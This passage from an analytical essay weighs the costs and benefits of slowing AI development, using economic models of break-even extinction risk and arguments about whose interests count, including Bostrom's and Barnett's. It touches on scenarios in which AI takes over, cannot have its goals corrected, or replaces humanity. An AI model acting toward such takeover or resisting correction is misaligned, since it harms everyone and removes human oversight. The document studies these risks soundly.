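| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a two-in-three chance of being 55 times richer. With γ = 2, it should accept only about a 4 percent chance of extinction. As people get richer, another dollar does less for them and they have more to lose by dying, and both effects are much stronger with γ = 2.

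The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ in the table. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and both are well within the range of expert opinion.

### Why longer lives count for more than riches

Jones adds medicine in a second model. In this model, growth happens over time, and society decides once whether to adopt AI. If it does, there is an immediate, one-time chance that everyone dies. If people survive, consumption grows faster and they may also live longer.

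With γ = 2, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/c. Jones discounts later years by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, and assumes that another 1 percent of people die each year, so later years lose weight at a total rate of 2 percent. A constant 7 a year is then worth 7/0.02, or 350. The other part, 1/c, shrinks by 2 percent a year as consumption grows at its usual rate, so it is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25. Welfare without AI is therefore

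7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

If AI raises growth to 10 percent, welfare becomes

7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

Adopting AI is worthwhile if 341.7 times the chance of survival exceeds 325. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

Suppose AI also halves mortality to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. Welfare rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, and the break-even risk rises to 29 percent. Nearly all of this comes from longer life. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the break-even risk would still be 26 percent. Even if AI cut mortality by only a tenth and raised growth to 10 percent, the break-even risk would be almost 10 percent.

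Higher consumption adds so little because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, the average American already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so even infinite consumption could make a year of life only one-sixth better. Longer life has no such limit, because it adds more good years. Extinction takes years away, so Jones describes mortality and existential risk as in the same units.

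The next table gives the break-even risks for 10 percent growth and for a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity | Singularity, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so any chance of infinite consumption outweighs any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer values above 1.

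The break-even risk also depends heavily on the discount rate. When Jones lowers the rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the break-even risk for a singularity with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if mortality halves. At the lower rate, later years lose hardly any weight, so an improvement that lasts forever becomes far more valuable. Part of that value comes from the growing population in the model, and people disagree about whether adding people to the world makes it better.

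Jones published the paper in 2024 in *American Economic Review: Insights*, as *The AI Dilemma*.

### Adding ordinary growth and delay

The answer also depends on how fast the economy would grow without AI. In Jones's first model, growth stops when society switches the AI off. In Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma*, the economy grows 2 percent a year without AI, and the risk builds up over time instead of arriving all at once. With 10 percent growth from AI, a 1 percent yearly risk and nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2, society should not switch it on at all.

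Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI growth of 30 percent. The pause improves welfare only when utility is not very curved and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent, and in the best case it makes the future 3.27 percent more valuable. Otherwise, the benefits lost by waiting outweigh the added safety, and the future becomes around 0.4 percent less valuable. These results depend on how much safer six months would make AI, which Houlden assumes rather than estimates.

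We can apply Jones's second model to the two-year slowdown in the same way. Suppose that γ is 2, that growth stays at 2 percent until AI arrives, and that AI then raises it to 10 percent. If adopting AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, the slowdown must lower that risk by more than about 0.35 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI would also halve mortality, the risk would have to fall by 1.3 points, which is impossible because the risk is only 1 percent, so the government should not delay. These figures fall within the range we found by counting lives.

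A risk can be low enough to justify adopting AI but still high enough to justify waiting. An AI that halves mortality and carries a 20 percent risk passes Jones's test, because the break-even risk is 29 percent. But a two-year slowdown would be better still if it lowered the risk by just over half a percentage point. A government can use Jones's break-even risk to decide whether to have AI at all, but it would be a mistake to use it as an argument against any delay.

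### Why another model accepts far less risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious result with similar equations. They consider AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people and that takes over the most important decisions. The economy grows 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and 30 percent with one, but after a takeover the AI may kill everyone. Their main case uses γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a 3 percent discount rate.

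| How extinction might happen | When society should accept the AI |
|---|---|
| Possibly, at the moment of takeover | If the chance is below 0.28% |
| Certainly, at a known later date | If that date is at least 196 years away |
| Possibly, after 50 years, because nobody can correct the AI's goals | If the chance is below 1.2%, given a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction |
| Eventually, through a danger that keeps growing as people get richer | Never |

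For immediate extinction, the acceptable risk is 45 percent with γ = 1, but only about 0.001 percent with γ = 2. This range is far wider than Jones's, mainly because the value of life differs between the two models. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level and measure consumption as a multiple of that level. We can infer from their results that people start out consuming about 47,000 times the minimum. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If we put Jones's value into their equation and leave everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

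Jones's value is easier to defend because it comes from what Americans spend to avoid small risks. The other value implies that people living on $40,000 a year would pay about $17 million for one more year of life. The 0.28 percent threshold is therefore weak evidence that society should reject AI.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI. Even with γ = 1, they would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They would accept such a large loss because, in this model, growth of 30 percent a year makes up an eightfold loss in about seven years, so they would become rich only about seven years later.

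### Science with a risk of engineered pandemics

Clancy's 2023 study of the returns to science covers a danger that is usually smaller than extinction. It compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause makes people poorer and less healthy than they would have been, but it also delays bad actors from gaining dangerous new biological abilities through science. Clancy took the benefits from historical trends and the risks of engineered pandemics from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which experts and superforecasters disagreed widely.

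A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows how such a model produces a threshold. Suppose a year of science permanently raises incomes by 0.25 percent. At a 2 percent discount rate, this is worth 0.25/0.02, or 12.5 percent of one year's income. A one-year pause gives up that gain but avoids one year of the extra deaths from pandemics. If a life is valued at $10 million, or about 116 years of average American income, the pause is worthwhile when the extra deaths exceed 12.5/116, or about 0.11 percent of the population. Worldwide that is 9 million deaths in a year, more than the roughly 7 million recorded for the whole COVID-19 pandemic. Health benefits from science would raise the threshold further.

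Clancy finds that the returns to science are strongly positive if we ignore the possibility that science ends advanced civilisation. If we include it, the result depends on whose forecasts we believe and how much we value the distant future. The same is probably true of AI. Ordinary disasters would have to be very large and frequent to outweigh the benefits of faster progress, so the case for slowing down depends mostly on the risk of extinction and other permanent losses.

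### How much to spend on safety

A government that allows AI development can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person.

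Spending may not remove the whole risk, so Jones models how well it works. In the March 2025 version, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones assumes that γ is 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives results between 5.9 and 29.5 percent, with the highest for a society that gives some weight to future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

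The 15.8 percent is hard to reconcile with the value of life in the model. Spending that much comes to about $134,000 per person over ten years and lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. That is about $40 million for each expected death prevented, four times the value Jones starts from. This is apparently because the equations measure spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years' income. If both were in the same unit, the first dollar spent would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend under the main assumptions would be zero. The simulations use the same equations, so their average is doubtful too.

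Jones's more modest conclusion is that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is usually justified. For the United States, this is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. Over ten years it would cost about $8,500 per person. At $10 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. Under Jones's own assumptions about how well spending works, it would achieve less than half of that reduction. The case for spending this much therefore depends on finding better ways to reduce the risk than the model assumes, or on the risk being greater than 1 percent.

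The economist Joshua Gans doubts that money alone would help. In *i think we will be ok*, he argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's improvement dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the remedy, the main sacrifice for safety is the benefits that people lose by waiting.

### How far to trust the results

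In all these models, the answer depends heavily on γ. In Jones's second model, the break-even risk for growth alone is 35 percent near γ = 1, about 10 percent at γ = 1.5 (the value Growiec and Prettner prefer), and 4.9 percent at γ = 2. Economists have to estimate γ from ordinary decisions about work, saving and insurance, and nobody has observed how people choose when they might become 55 times richer.

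The ceiling on utility may also be set too low. Houlden relays an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that new products can raise it. A person with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine, so unlimited wealth is worth more now than it was then. If AI keeps inventing things people badly want, growth could be worth more than the models with γ above 1 allow. Some of the best inventions would probably be medical, though, and Jones's second model already counts the years of life they add.

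Jones also assumes that extinction is only as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. In his model, the certain death of 10 percent of people is as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two differently, and that this could justify accepting less risk.

Governments have behaved as if extinction mattered less than Jones's model assumes. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at American spending on asteroid defence. By a rough estimate, about $3 billion has lowered the ten-year chance of an impact that kills the US population by 0.0012 percentage points. For 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected deaths prevented, at around $0.75 million each. Jones's model uses $7.5 million for a life ten years from now, which is ten times as much.

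This is Starr's method, and it has the same weakness, because what people spend may differ from what they would choose to spend if they understood the risk. Chevalier suggests that the public may have trouble judging tiny probabilities, and that countries may leave others to pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers another explanation, that people have less incentive to invest in avoiding extinction when the threat is greater. None of these explanations shows that a life is worth less when everyone is in danger, but they do suggest that voters may not support the spending that the models would justify.

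The models also spread AI's gains evenly. If half the population got 10 percent growth and the other half stayed at 2 percent, the break-even risk in Jones's second model with γ = 2 would fall from 4.9 to 2.5 percent, because everyone would face the danger but only half would benefit. Even if everyone's consumption grew at 10 percent, a person with a quarter of the average American's consumption should accept a 21 percent risk of extinction, while someone with twice the average should accept only 2.4 percent. Poor people therefore have more reason than rich people to want fast AI development, provided that its benefits reach them. But everyone faces the same extinction risk, so no government can give each group the level it prefers.

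Jones does not claim that the models settle whether to shut AI down. They omit spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous, both of which could make a risky technology worth having later. The calculations can also contain errors. In August 2025, Houlden corrected one in the code for finding the best length of a pause, and some pauses that had seemed to do more harm than good turned out to be worthwhile.

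The decimal places in the results therefore mean little. In the 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 percent, just above the 4.9 percent maximum that growth alone would justify in Jones's second model. That 0.1-point difference is too small to justify rejecting AI. The maximum rises to 8.7 percent if a year of life is worth three years of consumption instead of six, and falls to 2.6 percent if it is worth twelve.

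## Deciding whose interests count

Suppose the two-year slowdown leads to 12.4 million more deaths but lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8.2 million lives in expectation. A government that counts only people alive today should reject it. But extinction would also prevent the next generation from existing. If that generation would also have 8.2 billion members, a government that counts them as much as people alive today should go ahead with the slowdown on the same facts about AI, because it would save 16.4 million lives in expectation.

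On a person-affecting view, we count only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, while on an impersonal view we also count the welfare of possible future people. A policy as large as an AI slowdown changes when people meet and conceive children. Somebody will be alive in 2150 either way, but after a few generations almost everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without the policy. Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that the person-affecting view therefore leaves almost no future people to consider.

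People who hold a person-affecting view say that nobody is worse off for never having existed. On this view, a couple who decide against having a child do not wrong that child, though they may disappoint the grandparents. Critics ask us to imagine that everyone becomes infertile and then lives out a happy life. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but on a strict person-affecting view it is bad only if it makes life worse for those already alive. Critics also argue that if an earlier generation had staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of living forever and lost, we would not be here.

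### Why future people make safety more important than speed

*Astronomical Waste* first estimates how many future lives a delay in settling space would prevent. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If people could settle it and each star supported 10 billion of them, it would hold 10^23 people at a time. Each century of delay would then prevent about 10^23 lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be far greater, at about 10^29 lives per second. For this estimate, Bostrom assumes that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17.

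Bostrom argues that avoiding an existential catastrophe matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny part of the future that an existential catastrophe would destroy.

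Suppose the settled future would last a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of it, and lowering existential risk by one percentage point would gain about as much. Bostrom therefore considers a one-point reduction worth more than ten million years of delay. By the same arithmetic, the two-year slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than 0.0000002 percentage points. When we counted only the lives of people alive today, the slowdown had to lower the risk by 0.15 points to break even, which is 750,000 times as much.

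Someone who values friendship, knowledge or art can accept this argument without being a utilitarian, provided that more of these things is better and that they matter as much in the distant future as they do now. Bostrom thinks the argument still holds if later benefits are discounted somewhat, but it fails if they are discounted at a constant yearly rate. At 1 percent a year, even an endless future is worth only 100 times as much as the present year, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth one year of delay.

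### Counting only people alive today

*Astronomical Waste* also considers a utilitarian with a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to enjoy the settled future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person. Bostrom regards this as a huge disaster, but of roughly the same order as world poverty and disease. If some people now alive might live that long, they could lose a great deal either through extinction or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. This utilitarian then has to balance safety against speed, while one with an impersonal view should always choose safety.

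Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence works out the person-affecting side of that comparison. Its simplest model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Without it, people live for another 40 years on average. With it, there is a probability x that everyone dies at once, and otherwise they live for 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

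(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97 percent. In general, launching is better if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If superintelligence only extends the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If it also makes life twice as good, the limit rises to 67 percent.

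The 97 percent limit is high because the assumed benefit is so large, and it would stay high even if that benefit were unlikely. Suppose a safe superintelligence has only a 10 percent chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and otherwise people gain nothing. The average is then 176 years, and the limit is still 77 percent. In Jones's models, too, longer lives justify much more risk than higher incomes do.

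The simple model ignores risk aversion. Someone who followed it would not care whether they took or refused the earlier coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying today. Bostrom's later models therefore give each extra year of life less value than the one before. The parameter γ sets how quickly the value falls, and its value of 0.26 comes from health economics. Using this γ in the simple model lowers the limit only to 93 percent. But a person with this γ would still accept up to a 40 percent chance of dying today to double their remaining life, and most people would probably accept less.

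Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient fits this model well. Whether the patient should have surgery depends on how much risk they can tolerate, how much better they would feel afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. The decision to launch superintelligence depends on the same things, with safety research in the role of the better surgeon. But other people live on when a patient dies in surgery, while a failed launch would leave no survivors. A model that adds up the remaining years of people now alive gives no extra weight to that difference.

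### Who gains most from speed

People with little time left have less to lose from a failed launch. The table applies Bostrom's formula to people in different situations.

| Person | Highest acceptable risk if life becomes 20 years longer | Highest acceptable risk if life lasts 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years left | 80% | 99.6% |
| 40 years left | 33% | 97.1% |
| 40 years left, and life becomes twice as good | 67% | 98.6% |
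| 60 years left | 25% | 95.7% |

Old and sick people also have less time to wait for a safer launch. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant, someone with an average of five years left has about a one-in-three chance of dying during a two-year slowdown. For someone with 60 years left, the chance is about one in thirty. Poor people have more to gain if superintelligence makes everyone rich, and they tend to die sooner. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average remaining years but, according to Bostrom, doesn't close it.

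Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a position called prioritarianism. A government that accepts this view should give extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor, and so has a reason to advance AI faster if the benefits reach them.

Whether old people are badly off in the relevant sense is also debatable, because an 80-year-old has few years left but has already had many. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived should weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He thinks the younger one has no stronger claim to the dose, since without it both would have lives of the same length.

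Another view is that a life is complete at about 70, so dying earlier is a misfortune but living longer adds little. This would favour a later launch, because old people would gain little from success while young people could lose much in a disaster. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem less valuable because they now bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health, so they evidently valued the time they had left.

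### Is a 97 percent risk of extinction acceptable?

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 percent of people, with the other 3 percent living for 1,400 years. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic used this equivalence to argue against the model. Hardly anyone would kill 97 percent of humanity to give the rest very long lives. The gamble seems even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children and rebuild.

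Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. The later models include risk aversion and the option of waiting. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers are the same. A lottery also produces very unequal outcomes, whereas everyone shares the same fate in the gamble.

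The first reply is fair, and quoting 97 percent as Bostrom's recommendation misrepresents the paper. But the later models still count extinction only as the deaths of the people alive at the time, so the objection applies to them too, at lower levels of risk. The distinction between killing people and letting them die is a better defence for a government that declines to regulate AI than for a company that builds the dangerous system.

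Bostrom also notes that a launch could fail without causing extinction, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive. On the model's assumptions, the acceptable chance of building such a system could therefore exceed 97 percent, perhaps even reaching 100 percent. That is hard to accept unless one thinks it matters very little who controls the future.

### What people want besides a longer life

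The model measures only how long and how well people live, but people also want things they won't live to experience. Bostrom does consider love for relatives, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchild's sake while the grandchild may prefer an earlier one for the grandmother's. This covers only relatives who are already alive.

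The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis has no place for his concern for future generations. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Overriding their wishes on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests would be paternalistic. He also criticises Bostrom's paper for ignoring consent.

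Caring about humanity's survival is compatible with a person-affecting view, because the people who care about it already exist. Even modest concern for it can justify a longer wait before launching AI. One of Bostrom's models includes the option of waiting. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, people who want only to maximise their life expectancy should launch after about 9 years, when the risk is still 32 percent. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 22 years and face a risk of 16 percent.

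It is unclear how strong this concern is. Birth rates are falling, and governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing disasters in the distant future. In a 2019 survey, Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that most people did not see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. But most did when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future. People's answers therefore seem to depend on whether they have that future in mind.

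### What the 2026 paper leaves out

Bostrom says that the paper adopts the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". In his view, it lets Bostrom make a case for speed and then disown it when challenged. He also argues that a thinker is responsible for what he chooses to publish first at such a dangerous time. In the online discussion, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so he considers its implications worth working out.

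The paper counts only the interests of people now alive, as its subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, indicates. Philosophers often study one assumption at a time, but some of the paper's best-known lines, including the comparison with surgery, appear without that condition. The paper does not recommend any policy, and a government that draws on it should add "if only people now alive count" to the conclusion.

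The paper also sets aside digital minds. If AI systems can be happy or suffer, their interests may count as well, and there could eventually be far more of them than of us. Bostrom says that effective treatments for ageing, if developed without superintelligence, would justify waiting considerably longer, but he does not estimate how likely they are. Such treatments would affect how long to wait much more than they would affect the simple model's limit, which would fall only from 97 to 94 percent even if people had 80 years left without superintelligence.

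### Giving even more weight to people alive today

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) goes further than Bostrom, arguing that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing law will do in 20 years, and no one would start a devastating war because of its supposed benefits in the distant future. He therefore thinks we should judge AI mainly by its effects on people alive today and in the near future.

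Barnett argues that extinction caused by AI is not an exception, even though extinction seems like an effect we can be sure would last. He accepts that this is true of an asteroid, which could leave a planet without intelligent life. But AI systems that killed us would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxies in our place. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed but would not leave the universe empty.

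This reply works only if a civilisation of AIs would be worth about as much as ours. Barnett argues that sophisticated machines could be conscious and that nothing about biological brains makes them uniquely valuable. But even if machines can be conscious, the ones that killed us might not be, or they might use the galaxies for something worthless or cruel. And people who want human beings to continue, not just minds of some kind, would still lose what they care about.

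Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. Counting lives gives similar answers. A ten-point reduction prevents 820 million expected deaths, far more than the roughly 62 million people who die in a year. A one-point reduction prevents 82 million expected deaths, while about 620 million people die in ten years, so the ten-year delay does more harm than good if AI would have prevented more than about 13 percent of those 620 million deaths.

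Barnett's support for faster development depends on facts as well as values. He thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would barely reduce it, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through use rather than pauses. This is a good argument about technologies whose early failures killed few people, but it relies on engineers surviving those failures to learn from them. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Barnett concedes that his case depends largely on the risk being low, although he would reject the appeal to enormous numbers of future people regardless.

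### Doubts about astronomical stakes

One can count future people fully and still doubt that there will be astronomically many of them. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that people who call existential risk overwhelmingly important often also think it is high, but that if it stays high, humanity will not last long enough to have an enormous future.

If humanity faces the same risk r in every century, it can expect to survive for another (1 − r)/r centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that figure from four centuries to five if r is 20 percent, and from 99 to 100 if r is 1 percent, a gain of one century in both cases. Lowering this century's risk from 20 percent to 19 is worth only five years, compared with more than ten million in *Astronomical Waste*.

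The larger figure holds only if the risk soon falls to almost nothing and stays there. Some people expect this because they think humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, which superintelligence might end by protecting us from all other threats. Thorstad considers the assumption questionable. If it is correct, a safe launch is so valuable that it is worth waiting a long time to get it right. Otherwise, even a year or two of delay is not trivial compared with the gain in safety.

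The figure of 10^23 people also depends on our descendants wanting to fill the available space, although birth rates are now falling in most of the world. But the case for the slowdown doesn't require such large figures. Four more centuries at the present population would include about five more sets of 8.2 billion lifetimes, and one set was enough to reverse the answer in the example at the start of this section.

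### Preventing catastrophes without appealing to the far future

Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the appeal to future generations because, taken literally, it requires people today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. On the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*, a government should accept 12.4 million extra deaths from the two-year slowdown to reduce risk by just over 0.0000002 percentage points, which in expectation would save about 16 people now alive.

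Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. If each life is valued at $10 million, lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. This figure leaves out future people and everyone abroad. Shulman and Thornley would also include whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for later generations, as governments do when they pay to protect wildlife that few voters will ever see.

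Toby Ord argues that concern for the future doesn't have to be so extreme. Many moral traditions hold that it would be especially wrong for one generation to cause human extinction, but they don't require that generation to sacrifice everything to avoid a tiny risk of it. A government could therefore treat extinction as worse than the deaths it involves without multiplying by 10^23.

Shulman and Thornley's approach is most useful when safety costs money. A slowdown also leads to deaths, and standard cost-benefit analysis values each life at the same $10 million, so the break-even risk of 0.15 points still applies however much the government is willing to spend.

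### Futures worse than extinction

Some outcomes could be worse than extinction, which we have so far treated as the worst. A regime with total control of AI might keep people in misery for centuries, or someone might create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer. Bostrom's simple model leaves out such outcomes, because in it a failed launch means death, which has a value of zero.

We can add them by supposing that a launch also has a probability y of giving everyone 1,400 years so bad that each cancels out one good year. Launching is then worthwhile only if x + 2y is below 97 percent. With a 10 percent chance of this outcome, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97 to 77 percent. If each bad year instead cancels out ten good years, x + 11y must be below 97 percent, and a 10 percent chance of this outcome rules out a launch even with no risk of extinction.

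On an impersonal view, future suffering could be as vast as the happiness *Astronomical Waste* describes. Reducing the risk of extinction would then be good only if the future it preserves is likely to contain more good than bad. People who give priority to preventing suffering therefore care less about whether humanity settles space than about who controls the technology when it does. They have reason to support a slowdown if it gives people time to prevent tyranny and cruelty, but not if it lets a more ruthless developer take the lead.

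### Dividing weight between moral views

A government that cannot decide between these views could give each some weight. The obvious method is to average their verdicts according to how plausible each view seems, as one would average over uncertain facts, but the view with the largest numbers then almost always determines the result. If there is a 1 percent chance that extinction really amounts to the loss of 10^23 lives, the other 99 percent hardly affects the average loss, which is at least 10^21 lives, or more than 100 billion times the present population.

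Bostrom prefers a moral parliament, in which each view has seats in proportion to its plausibility and the members bargain. A view with 1 percent of the seats cannot determine policy on its own, however high the stakes are according to that view. Members who care mainly about the far future would give up almost anything for lower existential risk, while members who represent people now alive want cures quickly. They might agree to slow frontier AI and fund faster clinical trials and specialised medical AI. But there is no agreed method for assigning the seats or predicting the bargain.

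A simpler approach is to ask how many times worse extinction would have to be than the deaths of everyone now alive to justify the slowdown. If the slowdown lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and leads to 12.4 million more deaths, extinction would have to be about 1.5 times worse. With 59.5 million more deaths it would have to be about 7 times worse, and with 124 million about 15 times. Someone who sees extinction as no worse than the deaths it involves should therefore reject the slowdown in all three cases, while someone who gives full weight to just 20 future generations, each as large as ours, should accept it in all three.

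## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

A government needs a probability for each outcome to calculate an expected value, but estimates for superintelligence vary widely. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90 percent of researchers' answers about the chance of extinction or similar disasters ran from 0 to 70 percent. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can defend a single set of probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. Roulette involves only risk, because anyone can work out the odds from the wheel. John Maynard Keynes thought that nobody could calculate the probability of a European war or predict the price of copper in twenty years that way. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds to these examples the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years, and asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10, 20,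 40 and 60 percent.

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows how people react to such uncertainty. Two urns each hold 100 balls, which are red or black. The first holds 50 of each colour, but the mixture in the second is unknown. You name a colour, draw a ball from either urn and win $100 if it matches. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this. They would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50 percent chance in that urn, but the two chances must add up to 100 percent.

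Some economists think this preference is a mistake. Howard Raiffa pointed out that if you toss a coin to decide which colour to name, you have exactly a 50 percent chance of winning from the second urn, whatever it contains. Others think it is reasonable to prefer odds you know. Raiffa's trick works because red and black pay the same prize, whereas wrongly assuming that AI is safe could be far worse than wrongly assuming that it is dangerous.

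### Four rules and one table

Several decision rules need fewer probabilities than expected value does, or none at all. To compare them, consider three possible cases: AI is safe even without a slowdown, it is dangerous but fixable with more time, or it is dangerous and not fixable. The table uses invented values, from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best outcome, with 40 for life with today's AI and nothing stronger. The slowdown lowers the value by 5 points if AI is safe anyway, because the benefits arrive later, but it prevents the disaster if developers can fix the danger in the extra time.

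| Option | Safe anyway | Dangerous but fixable | Dangerous and not fixable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Slowdown | 95 | 90 | 0 |
| Permanent stop | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Full speed and the slowdown can both end in extinction, so this rule favours the permanent stop.

Another rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what you get and the most you could have got in the same state. If AI is safe, a government that stops it forever gets 40 instead of 100, a regret of 60. Full speed has a regret of 90 if the danger is fixable. The slowdown's largest regret is 40, which arises if the danger is not fixable, so a government following this rule would choose the slowdown.

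The next table gives the results for both rules and the expected values for an optimist and a more worried person. The three percentages are the chances of the states, in the same order as before.

| Option | Worst case | Largest regret | Expected value at 95, 3 and 2% | Expected value at 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 90 | **95** | 60 |
| Slowdown | 0 | **40** | 93 | **75** |
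| Permanent stop | **40** | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The optimist should choose full speed and the worried person the slowdown. If s is the probability that AI is safe anyway and f the probability that it is dangerous but fixable, the slowdown has the higher expected value when

95s + 90f > 100s

which means that f must be more than one eighteenth of s. If AI is 90 percent likely to be safe, a chance of just over 5 percent that it is dangerous but fixable is enough. The probability that the danger is not fixable plays no part in this comparison, since everyone dies either way. It matters only for the permanent stop, which beats the slowdown once that probability exceeds about 56 to 58 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably put it higher than that.

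A government may therefore not need exact probabilities to decide. Sunstein calls uncertainty bounded when we know only the range a probability falls in. He recommends checking whether one option is better throughout that range. Suppose the government is sure only that AI is between 60 and 90 percent likely to be safe and at least 6 percent likely to be dangerous but fixable. The slowdown then has the highest expected value throughout these ranges.

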